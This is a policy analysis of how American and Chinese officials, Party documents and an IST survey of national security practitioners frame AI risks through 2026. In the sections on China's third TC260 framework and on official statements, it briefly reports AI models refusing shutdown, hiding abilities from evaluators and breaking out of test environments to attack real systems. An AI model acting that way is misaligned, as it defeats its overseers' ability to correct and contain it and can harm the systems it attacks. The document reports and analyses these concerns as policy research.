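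The best-remembered line from JD Vance's speech on AI and the EU is that nobody will win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The line is weaker evidence about Vance's beliefs than it sounds, because he was addressing European governments that had recently adopted AI rules he disliked, and he was using "safety" to refer to those rules. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he also said not all safety concerns "go out the window". The speech does establish that he ranked growth and American leadership ahead of precaution.

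The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, follows the same ranking. It opens with a statement by Trump that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has 30 headed parts in three "pillars". Many are about growth through deregulation, power supply, factories and worker training. Others would have the Pentagon secure priority access to computing power in a national emergency, would tighten chip controls, or aim to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

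The plan warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it told federal agencies to test for this. Although otherwise deregulatory, it also called for a binding rule requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

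Only one of the plan's 30 parts concerns whether people can understand and control AI systems. The plan says that developers often cannot explain a model's output, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. None of the plan's three pillars mentions AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or AI that speeds up AI research. Moran later cited the interpretability and control work as a way to oversee automated AI research. It may help with that, but the White House gave a different reason for funding it.

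In September 2026, Trump changed his vocabulary more than his priorities. He told the United Nations on September 22 that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an order to that effect, which also gave officials 60 days to propose a definition of the term (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump meant AI when he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" on November 6, whereas Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence referred to a mind smarter than any human and beyond human control. Counting uses of the term would therefore make the two appear to disagree directly about the same thing.

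On September 29, the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document creates no legal duty or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

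The accord's wording is more surprising than its mechanism, because the president signed a text about alignment nineteen months after the Paris summit. According to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

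Two events of 2026 could have led to this: the announcement of Mythos in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July. The clause about unintended hacking fits the July attack much better, because the alarm over Mythos was mostly about what people might do with it. But the companies make the promises in the accord ("each of our companies"), and their staff have used the word "alignment" for years. Trump's signature shows what he was willing to endorse, which may differ from what worries him. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

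Trump's remarks that autumn support Basu's claim. By October 2 he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his summit with Xi had just produced an agreement to talk. In a November 6 post, he promised to help states that want to become "RICH" from AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports both the post and a new Justice Department task force on foreign adversaries and criminals who misuse advanced AI. The task force is consistent with his earlier view that law enforcement can handle bad actors.

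Trump now also expresses some caution. In Manila on November 17 he told South-East Asian leaders that AI looked bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that "we have to be careful with it like everything else", as HeadTopics' *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila* (2026) reports. On December 4, at the site of a new chip factory in Phoenix, he said that superintelligence "might be too super" at times. Minutes later he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). He did not say what to be careful about, and by adding "like everything else" he treated AI as an ordinary hazard.

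### How often each concern comes up

The ratings below are a judgement based on these occasions, not a count. They probably overstate how much Congress talks about misalignment, because reporters covered the hearing and the roundtable partly for their talk of AGI and destruction. A random sample of floor speeches would mention misalignment less.

| Concern | Members of Congress | Trump, Vance and White House texts |
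|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | Common | Prominent throughout |
| Military advantage | Occasional | Prominent in the Action Plan, brief elsewhere |
| Geopolitical risk | Prominent in both parties | Prominent throughout |
| Misalignment | A minority in 2025, more members in 2026 | One part of the Action Plan; explicit in the accord |
| Misuse | Common | Prominent in the Action Plan and the accord |
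| Intelligence explosion | Rare | Absent |

When US officials and members of Congress talk about geopolitical risk, they nearly always mean losing to China rather than the rivalry escalating out of control. Representative Seth Moulton was the exception at the June 2025 hearing, where he suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI. Speeches are a poor guide to official thinking about military advantage, which Pentagon strategies and budgets cover in much more detail.

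The accord covers both misuse and misalignment in one sentence, which lists biological and chemical threats alongside models that hack on their own. The administration had long accepted that people could use AI to cause harm, but only recently endorsed language about AI acting by itself.

US officials and members of Congress say almost nothing in public about an intelligence explosion, which is odd when companies talk about it openly. Moran is the only member in these accounts who treated automated AI research as a danger in its own right. Officials may discuss an intelligence explosion in classified settings, or have it in mind when they talk about "winning", since a country that expected AI to improve itself would have a strong reason to want to be first. Public statements don't show whether officials are doing either of these or are simply not interested.

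The list of six concerns omits some of what members care about most. "Economic benefit" does not cover economic harm, yet jobs and electricity bills come up constantly. Representative Shontel Brown used her time at the 2025 hearing to ask about workers in her Ohio district. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate from January 2027, has said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres will be a top priority. Coding American statements with the six concerns alone would make these members appear to have little to say about AI.

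### Talking about China to an audience

A politician who brings up China may believe that China is the main danger, or may have learned that mentioning China helps him get something else he wants. The House China committee exists to deal with China, so members who want to discuss loss of control there have to connect it to China. Tokuda began with whether "authoritarian states like China or Russia" might lose control of their systems and only then added "including our own". Moulton presented his agreement as a limit on adversaries, though it would presumably bind the United States as well.

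Witnesses do the same. When Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark about Anthropic staff with ties to the Biden administration, he said the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Johnson asked him whether safety would slow America down, and Clark compared safety to airbags, which helped sell more cars. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, thought too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Clark's argument is reasonable for current products, but he would have had good reason to make it to that committee whether or not competition with China was his main worry.

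An explicit ranking of concerns is better evidence of a member's priorities than a mention of one concern. Representative Nancy Mace has said that if America falls behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She may be exaggerating, but she has said which concern comes first. Votes will be more informative still. A vote on the kind of pause Sanders wants would force a choice on members such as Krishnamoorthi, who have argued both for beating China and for keeping unsafe AI off the market. Members who mentioned China mainly to raise the subject could support a pause, especially if other countries joined, but those who fear China most would find that very hard.

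Politicians may also talk about AI safety to appeal to voters. In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A Democrat who called for a pause that week may have been alarmed, or may have been responding to public opinion. Sanders had said that the fear of AI running the world was less outrageous than people once thought well before he could cite the Hugging Face attack, so his alarm is probably not just a response to the election. Ansari called for a ban the morning after the vote, and the motive is harder to tell.

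## What Chinese leaders and Party documents say

Nearly everything Chinese leaders say about AI in public is prepared text. They don't debate it at public hearings or answer to voters about data centres. Much of each text repeats earlier ones, so a reader has to work out who issued it, which phrases are stock, what is new, and whether the wording comes from the central leadership or a lower level.

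### How to read an official text

A resolution of the Party's Central Committee or a summary of a Politburo meeting outranks a State Council plan, which outranks a ministry's programme or a technical standard. The leaders' choice of topic is also informative. CSET translated the official summary of Xi's April 2025 study session on AI, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). According to the translator's notes, the Politburo under Xi has held such a session about every six weeks, each on one policy issue, and the only earlier one on AI was in October 2018. At that rate, more than fifty sessions on other subjects came in between, so AI mattered to the leadership but did not dominate its agenda.

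Stock phrases are weak evidence. In the expert forum DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Charles Sun of Yale points out that five-year plans have for years included a formula about combining an effective market with a capable government. Repetition can also be a sign of trouble. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, noticed that the previous plan called only once for companies to lead innovation, while the new one devotes a whole chapter to it. He took this as a tacit admission that the problem was getting worse.

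Some stock words, such as "controllable", also have two meanings. At the April 2025 session, Xi asked for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. He also asked for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. Anyone who simply counted the word would treat chip policy as evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

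New wording is more informative than repeated wording. In April 2025, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated the call in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, and added that AI must be "always under human control" and that governments must "forestall loss of control".

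Within two months those additions had become stock phrases themselves. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on September 14 by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, repeats Xi's sentence on monitoring and human control almost word for word. A Foreign Ministry spokesman used several of the same phrases a day later. Because the framework and the spokesman repeat Xi's language, counting them and Xi's original statement as three separate expressions of concern would overstate the evidence.

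Leaders also adopt wording from people below them. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi used the idea in Shanghai, so technical experts may well have supplied it.

Local governments often go further than the central government, for their own reasons. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from the Shanghai conference, write that regional leaders earn good marks for jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A city that announces an AGI programme may therefore mainly want investment. Scholars go further still. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, warned of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and proposed that developers plan for worst cases and build in redundancy. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so the paper is only a sign of what people can publish there.

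### From the 2017 plan to the Third Plenum

The argument about AGI starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan. In his analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Matthew Johnson quotes a research item on "data-driven general artificial intelligence" models and theory, and another on AI with "strong generalization capabilities". He also writes that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, although the first item he quotes contains it. Heide found that the plan and its successors rarely mentioned general systems.

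At the 2018 study session, Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. Economic benefit and the fear of falling behind were therefore prominent from the start. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate adds that the practical priorities of those years were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A much-advertised AI "megaproject" spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects.

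The Politburo first called for developing general AI in April 2023, in a single sentence that told officials to prevent risks but did not name them. The state-run *Economic Daily* then defined general AI, in Heide's translation, as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition goes beyond a versatile chatbot, which would not need autonomy or creativity, but it does not compare the system with a human being.

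The ministries' response was small. The industry ministry added the term to a funding round, next to the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing's city government was more specific about safety than the Politburo had been. Its documents called for research on aligning models with human intent and also, out of concern for political control, for security assessments of any model that could mobilise public opinion.

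In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a long resolution on reform, which Xi and other Politburo members had drafted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, describe it as a manifesto for meeting economic goals and overcoming technological chokepoints. The resolution also proposed an "AI security oversight system". This brought AI risk into a document of the highest rank, but the wording does not make clear which risk the leaders meant. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and Paul Triolo notes that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control.

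### From Davos to the second safety framework

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025. In the passage MIRI quotes, he said "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He called for rules under the United Nations that would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than a Pandora's box.

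This is geopolitical risk in the sense of rivalry getting out of control. Ding may have meant what he said, but he was speaking to foreigners, and a country that is behind has good reason to advise the leading country against racing.

Three months later, Xi told the Politburo that China should "win superiority" in AI. He wanted the country to acknowledge its gaps, master high-end chips and basic software, and use AI to speed up scientific research. His speech takes up six paragraphs of the official summary, one of them about risks. He called the risks "unprecedented" but didn't describe any.

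In its August 2025 "AI+" Opinions, which set out the AI Plus programme, the State Council expected AI to bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In January 2026, the preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, compared the programme to a flywheel in which innovation leads to applications, which lead to more innovation. CAICT wanted a "safety core" inside the flywheel. In this picture, safety helps growth last and does not have to be traded off against it.

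TC260's safety frameworks are much more explicit about danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, compares the first two. The September 2024 framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version adds that a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence might come first. An expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website later mentioned threats to human survival.

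These sentences are about misalignment, and the "leap" they describe is close to an intelligence explosion. But the documents rank well below a Politburo summary in authority. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, who were also more worried than before about abuse of open-source models.

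### The Five-Year Plan, Xi in Shanghai and the third framework

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who gives these figures in the DigiChina forum, also found military metaphors about storming fortified positions and a vow to win the initiative in "fierce international competition". He thought the tone strikingly similar to that of Trump's AI Action Plan. In the same forum, Triolo says he thinks the new plan puts more emphasis on security and on keeping control of critical technologies because of the US chip controls that followed the previous plan. Most of the plan's AI measures are economic, such as cheaper computing for small firms and government purchases of computing services.

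The five-year plan includes a single clause on exploring paths to general-purpose AI, but the government work report of the same month, which sets the agenda for one year, has no such clause. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, concludes that the idea was worth including in the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year agenda. Her reading shows how much a document's rank and type can help in interpreting an ambiguous phrase.

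Xi appeared at the conference in Shanghai for the first time that July, the German broadcaster DW reported. The table compares what he said there with what he said at the Politburo session.

| Concern | Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | Upgrade old industries, open up new ones | A "new engine of world economic growth" |
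| Military advantage | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Geopolitical risk | "Win superiority"; master high-end chips | No "solo performance by a single country"; no overstretching of national security |
| Misalignment | AI should be controllable | "Forestall loss of control" |
| Misuse | Not named | "Abuses and malicious use" |
| Intelligence explosion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, apart from AI's "staggering speed" |

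Xi was more specific about the dangers of AI in 2026 than in April 2025, and less frank about wanting to win. The change of audience could explain both differences, because in April 2025 he was instructing officials, while in Shanghai he was addressing foreign governments and offering developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. He also put growth first among his four points and risk second. Neither text mentions armed forces, but Chinese leaders discuss them elsewhere, so the omission is not evidence that they are indifferent to military AI.

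TC260's third framework has the clearest statement on an intelligence explosion in any of these texts. Its preface describes a "self-accelerating" tendency (自加速态势), in which AI systems recursively improve themselves. It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of development will exceed human foresight and control, and calls for vigilance. The White House's AI texts contain no comparable statement.

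The same document describes how models have refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from evaluators, and broken out of test environments to attack real systems. The last of these resembles the Hugging Face attack of July. On misuse, the document warns that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex cyberattacks with instructions in ordinary language. It treats geopolitical risk as a supply problem and accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off chips and software. Although the document is about safety, it calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

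### The dispute over AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. The top leaders have never made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. They do want an economy that depends less on cheap exports, and AI in ordinary businesses serves that aim. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment in a project like the Manhattan Project.

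In *China's AI Strategy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Rinehart (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the April 2025 session. Xi's main instruction was to be "application-oriented", and most of what followed was about industry, data, procurement and education. Rinehart also cites ChinaTalk's account of the 2024 annual parliamentary meeting, which reported that some delegates had supported an AGI moonshot the year before but most now thought it too distant from China's economic problems.

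Rinehart's contrast with the United States is overstated. In May 2025, three months after Vance's speech in Paris, he wrote that American officials were obsessed with safety and alignment. His account of the Chinese text doesn't depend on that contrast and matches the official summary well.

Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson argues the opposite. He describes AGI as a "top-priority project" and traces it from the 2017 plan, through Xi's 2018 call to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI, to the "AI+" Opinions. His best evidence comes from local governments. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and the city followed in 2023 with measures to explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai published a list of AGI subfields in April 2025, the same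 month as Xi's Politburo session.

CSET researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a significant body of work dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. This work came from many institutions, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. The researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. Their findings show that the research is real and began before ChatGPT, but not how the Politburo ranks it, since a country with thousands of AI researchers will have some working on almost any topic.

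Johnson argues that a plan focused on using AI in factories and hospitals is not evidence against an AGI aim, because frontier research and diffusion support each other. In his view, applications bring growth and political legitimacy now, while research opens the way to AGI under Chinese control.

The point is reasonable, but Johnson often finds AGI where the officials did not mention it. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". When the industry ministry discussed "general large models" alongside industry-specific ones in June 2025, he concluded that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. The ministry's contrast suggests that "general" just meant suited to many uses, rather than to one industry such as steelmaking. The "AI+" passages he quotes are about agents and foundation models, and he calls them only "AGI-adjacent".

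The local programmes are also less impressive when read in detail. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate found that they cover healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Inner Mongolia's "general AI" competition of December 2023, which Johnson cites, attracted more than 120 companies and was accompanied by a centre for applying the technology in industry. The competition looks like an attempt to attract business to the province's data centres.

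Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke published in September 2025 and Johnson two weeks later, too early to use the Five-Year Plan. The plan has only a single clause about exploring AGI, and the annual work report does not mention it. One would expect more if AGI were a top-priority project, so this supports the reading that the leadership ranks diffusion first. But the clause shows that the leadership has not dismissed AGI as a goal.

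Part of the disagreement is about what AGI means. Graylin reports that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. By that definition, an official who wants AI in every factory is interested in something close to AGI. The disagreement is clearer if AGI means a machine that would give its first owner a decisive lead over everyone else, which no leader's text from 2017 to 2026 describes.

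Under Johnson's argument, every adoption policy is compatible with both readings, so more texts of the same kind won't show which is right. The two aims compete only over scarce resources, and advanced chips are scarce in China. Triolo expects the government to take part in allocating new production at SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. If officials gave most of the best chips to one or two labs to train ever more general models, while hospitals and manufacturers didn't get enough, that would be strong evidence for an AGI aim. Spreading the chips across many users would support the diffusion reading.

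So far the signs are mixed. According to contributors to the DigiChina forum, the Five-Year Plan calls for exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would suit frontier training. It also calls for pooling computing power nationally and sending work to underused data centres, which would serve other users. ChinaTalk proposed a similar test in 2025, namely whether the government starts to concentrate resources radically and changes its public tone. A secret project might go unnoticed for a while, but one that used a large share of the country's best chips would be hard to hide from the companies that had to do without them.

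Stricter export controls on Chinese models would be weaker evidence that the government believes AGI is near, because it might also restrict exports out of fear of misuse or to have something to bargain with. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that officials were considering such controls, while lab leaders told Graylin that they felt no pressure to keep their models closed.

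### Belief, domestic control or diplomacy

Chinese officials who say that AI must stay under control may believe that it could escape human control, have censorship in mind, or want to look responsible to foreigners. One official can have all three reasons.

The case for domestic control rests partly on accounts from people who deal with the regulators. Graylin's contacts told him in July 2026 that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, including keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. The labs treated safety as compliance and gave little thought to loss of control. *Китай отговори*, from the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, linked misuse of AI to political security and ideological stability. This is a second-hand summary, and Reuters' account of an article by Chen that September instead stresses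 the danger American models pose to China's critical infrastructure.

Triolo and Loke attended or followed the same conference as Graylin but came to a different view. Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and he quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Loke thinks Xi's distinction between risks inside and outside AI systems overlaps with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. The disagreement may arise because Graylin's account draws on regulators' contacts and commercial labs, whereas Triolo's draws on the safety panels and the researchers who attended them.

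Since then, officials have raised further concerns that censorship cannot easily explain. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, said on September 1 that frontier models escaping their test environments and attacking real systems called for particular vigilance. The Standard's longer version (2026) of the Reuters report, which quotes her, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The third framework also describes models deceiving their evaluators, which has nothing to do with forbidden content. Graylin's description of the regulators may already be out of date, or his contacts may work with a different part of the bureaucracy.

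The Chinese term for "loss of control" is looser than the translation suggests. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that the Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI. In general use, it covers anything that stops working according to the rules or to people's wishes. Guidelines of May 2026 for AI agents list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, and there it may mean little more than a program that malfunctions. The meaning is clearer in TC260's frameworks, which describe what the AI would do.

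Diplomacy is the hardest motive to rule out. Right after his sentence on human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an evident reference to American export controls. The third framework also has a full English version, so it may be meant for foreign readers as well as Chinese engineers.

MIRI's list of Chinese statements is a poor guide to motive for a similar reason. MIRI compiled it to demonstrate China's "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", and most of its official statements come from international settings, including Davos, the UN Security Council and the Shanghai conference. The July 2026 edition opens with a quote from Xi in Shanghai on keeping AI under human control but omits his next sentence, which is about national security. The list includes nothing from the April 2025 Politburo session, where Xi spoke of winning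 superiority.

Technical officials probably believe that advanced AI could act outside human control, because they keep adding details that do little for censorship or foreign policy. There is less evidence about what Xi believes. He has adopted the officials' vocabulary, and his authority makes that matter for policy whatever he thinks in private. Burdensome rules would be better evidence of belief than more speeches. The strongest evidence would be a standard for AI agents that delayed a popular Chinese product for reasons unrelated to its political content.

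### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by condemning "confrontation and vicious competition" and asking for open and inclusive development. *China Daily* called the three men's appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's version of the Reuters report.

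Beijing's rejection of Amodei's call to slow down does not show that it takes the risks lightly. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Almost any Chinese government would have rejected the whole package, however much it feared losing control of AI. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) focuses on the demands on chips, whereas Xinhua's short report mentions only the call to slow down.

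The state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide. That argument uses safety language for a diplomatic purpose, and coding it as concern about misalignment would miss this purpose.

On September 15, a reporter asked Guo about the slowdown again, and about how China assesses the risks. His answer, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), was calmer. He said that AI was developing at "incredible speed" and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against its "getting out of control". He pointed to the safety framework released the day before and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions. The September statements do not show whether China would slow down if the United States did so too and lifted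 its chip controls, because nobody had offered that.

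## Surveys, experiments and crisis exercises

Official statements can't show how Beijing would answer an offer that nobody has made. Surveys and exercises are better suited to such hypothetical questions, because researchers choose what to ask and can keep the answers anonymous. These studies have included a fair number of current and former American officials, but hardly anyone in the Chinese government.

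### The 2026 survey of American practitioners

The best American evidence of this kind comes from a survey of people who work on US national security, run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions. Most people answered online, 16 answered in an interview, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished.

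About 87 percent of respondents work or have worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of this group served in the Department of War, a third in the Executive Office of the President and about a sixth in Congress. The group includes retired generals and former under secretaries. IST published no separate results for people still in office, so the results don't distinguish serving Trump appointees, who have a say in policy now, from former Biden officials.

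Respondents each picked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two percent chose misuse by adversaries, and 51 percent chose automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI each drew 39 percent.

These options only roughly match the six concerns. IST's examples of misuse by adversaries were biological and cyber weapons made with AI. People worried about a terrorist with an engineered virus and people worried about Chinese military hackers would both choose that option, though the second worry is as much about geopolitical risk as about misuse. Ceding agency only partly overlaps with misalignment, because people can hand too many decisions to a system that does exactly what its developers intended.

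The survey also asked when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, a demanding definition of AGI. The median answer was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. Few members of Congress mention AGI in public, so these dates are striking coming from people who have worked in the same government. A minority rejected the question. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy."

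Respondents' median date for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 of them said it would never happen. This is the closest the published results come to addressing an intelligence explosion, but it is not very close because the question did not ask what would cause the step. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research could give the same date as someone who expects years of steady work by human engineers.

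### Loss of control and the 61 percent

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, a wide range for people in the same profession. Part of that spread is probably real disagreement, but the phrase "outside human control" is also vague. It could mean that AI systems have taken over the power grid, or that one of them briefly got out of a test environment. On the second reading, the break-in at Hugging Face would already count, so the right answer would now be 100 percent.

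Other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of something less severe than a disaster. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent.

IST's staff have sometimes overstated the results. Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the median estimate of the probability was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought this probably would not happen.

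The executive summary also calls it striking that 61 percent of those who answered two questions about catastrophic risk put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. One question was how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050, and the other was how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. For each, people chose a range, such as 1 percent to under 5 percent.

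Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions. Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name a limit (24 percent of those who answered the second question). The 56 divide as follows, with headcounts calculated by applying the published percentages to 56.

- 25 people (45 percent) put the risk in a higher range than their limit.
- 9 people (16 percent) put the risk and the limit in the same range.
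- 22 people (39 percent) put the risk in a lower range.

The first two groups add up to 34 people, which is 61 percent of 56 but only 31 percent of 111. Nobody knows how the other 55 would have compared the risk with their limit. If all of them thought the risk was below it, the figure for the whole sample would be 31 percent, and if none did, it would be 80 percent. People who already worry about catastrophe are probably more likely to have a number ready, so the 56 may be more alarmed than the rest.

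The answers of the nine people in the middle group are also ambiguous. Someone who chose "1 percent to under 5 percent" twice might think the risk is 4 percent and the limit 2 percent, or the reverse. So 25 people, which is 23 percent of the sample and fewer than half of the 56, clearly judged the risk to be higher than they would accept. The report's foreword nevertheless refers to "a majority of respondents", and a chart heading in the appendix states that "most experts" place the risk above their threshold.

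Small groups led to a similar error in the section on biological weapons, which only 25 people answered. A panellist at the launch said 70 percent of respondents thought AI already increased the risk of such weapons and another 33 percent expected it to within two to three years. In the report, 33 percent thought it already did and 37 percent expected it to within two to three years, which together make her 70 percent.

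It would still be noteworthy if twenty-five people with careers in national security thought their country was running an unacceptable risk, but it wouldn't show that they want to stop. The hypothetical deputy minister, who fears losing control of AI but would press on because a rival might get there first, could have given the same two answers.

### Speed, safety and China

The survey's policy chapter comes closer to a ranking. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this slightly skewed toward caution, which is fair, but the gap between the two sides is only about three people. The gap is wider among those with strong preferences, as 12 percent strongly prioritised safety and 2 percent speed.

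When respondents chose which kind of AI the country should develop first, the least popular option, at 10 percent, was systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which sounds a lot like AGI. The most popular options, at 28 percent each, were general-purpose systems with little autonomy and autonomous systems with a narrow purpose. The answers suggest that these practitioners would not have chosen the leading AI companies' priorities themselves, although wanting to develop something else first does not imply opposing AGI.

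Fifty-four percent of respondents thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the US and China, 7 percent thought it would lower it, and 27 percent were unsure. Sixty-one percent supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons. Of the diplomatic risks IST listed, respondents worried most about the lack of international norms for military AI. But they rated international coordination the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, well behind testing models before release.

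In Congress, geopolitical risk nearly always means losing to China. The practitioners also worry about that, but they ranked the erosion of American technological superiority third among the risks of military AI, behind AI that speeds up operations beyond human command (first) and lethal systems that act without human authorisation (second). Almost all of them (96 percent) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

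The table shows the survey's closest question on each of the six concerns.

| Concern | What IST asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic benefit | AI's greatest promise for humanity, in the respondent's own words | More than half named health; over a quarter named abundance or relief from work |
| Military advantage | Where AI offers the US military most | Cyber defence 73 percent; intelligence analysis 61 percent |
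| Geopolitical risk | AI's effect on US-China escalation | Higher 54 percent; lower 7 percent |
| Misalignment | Chance of AI outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent |
| Misuse | Top three threats to national security | 72 percent included misuse by adversaries |
| Intelligence explosion | Year of the step from AGI to superintelligence | Median 2038 |

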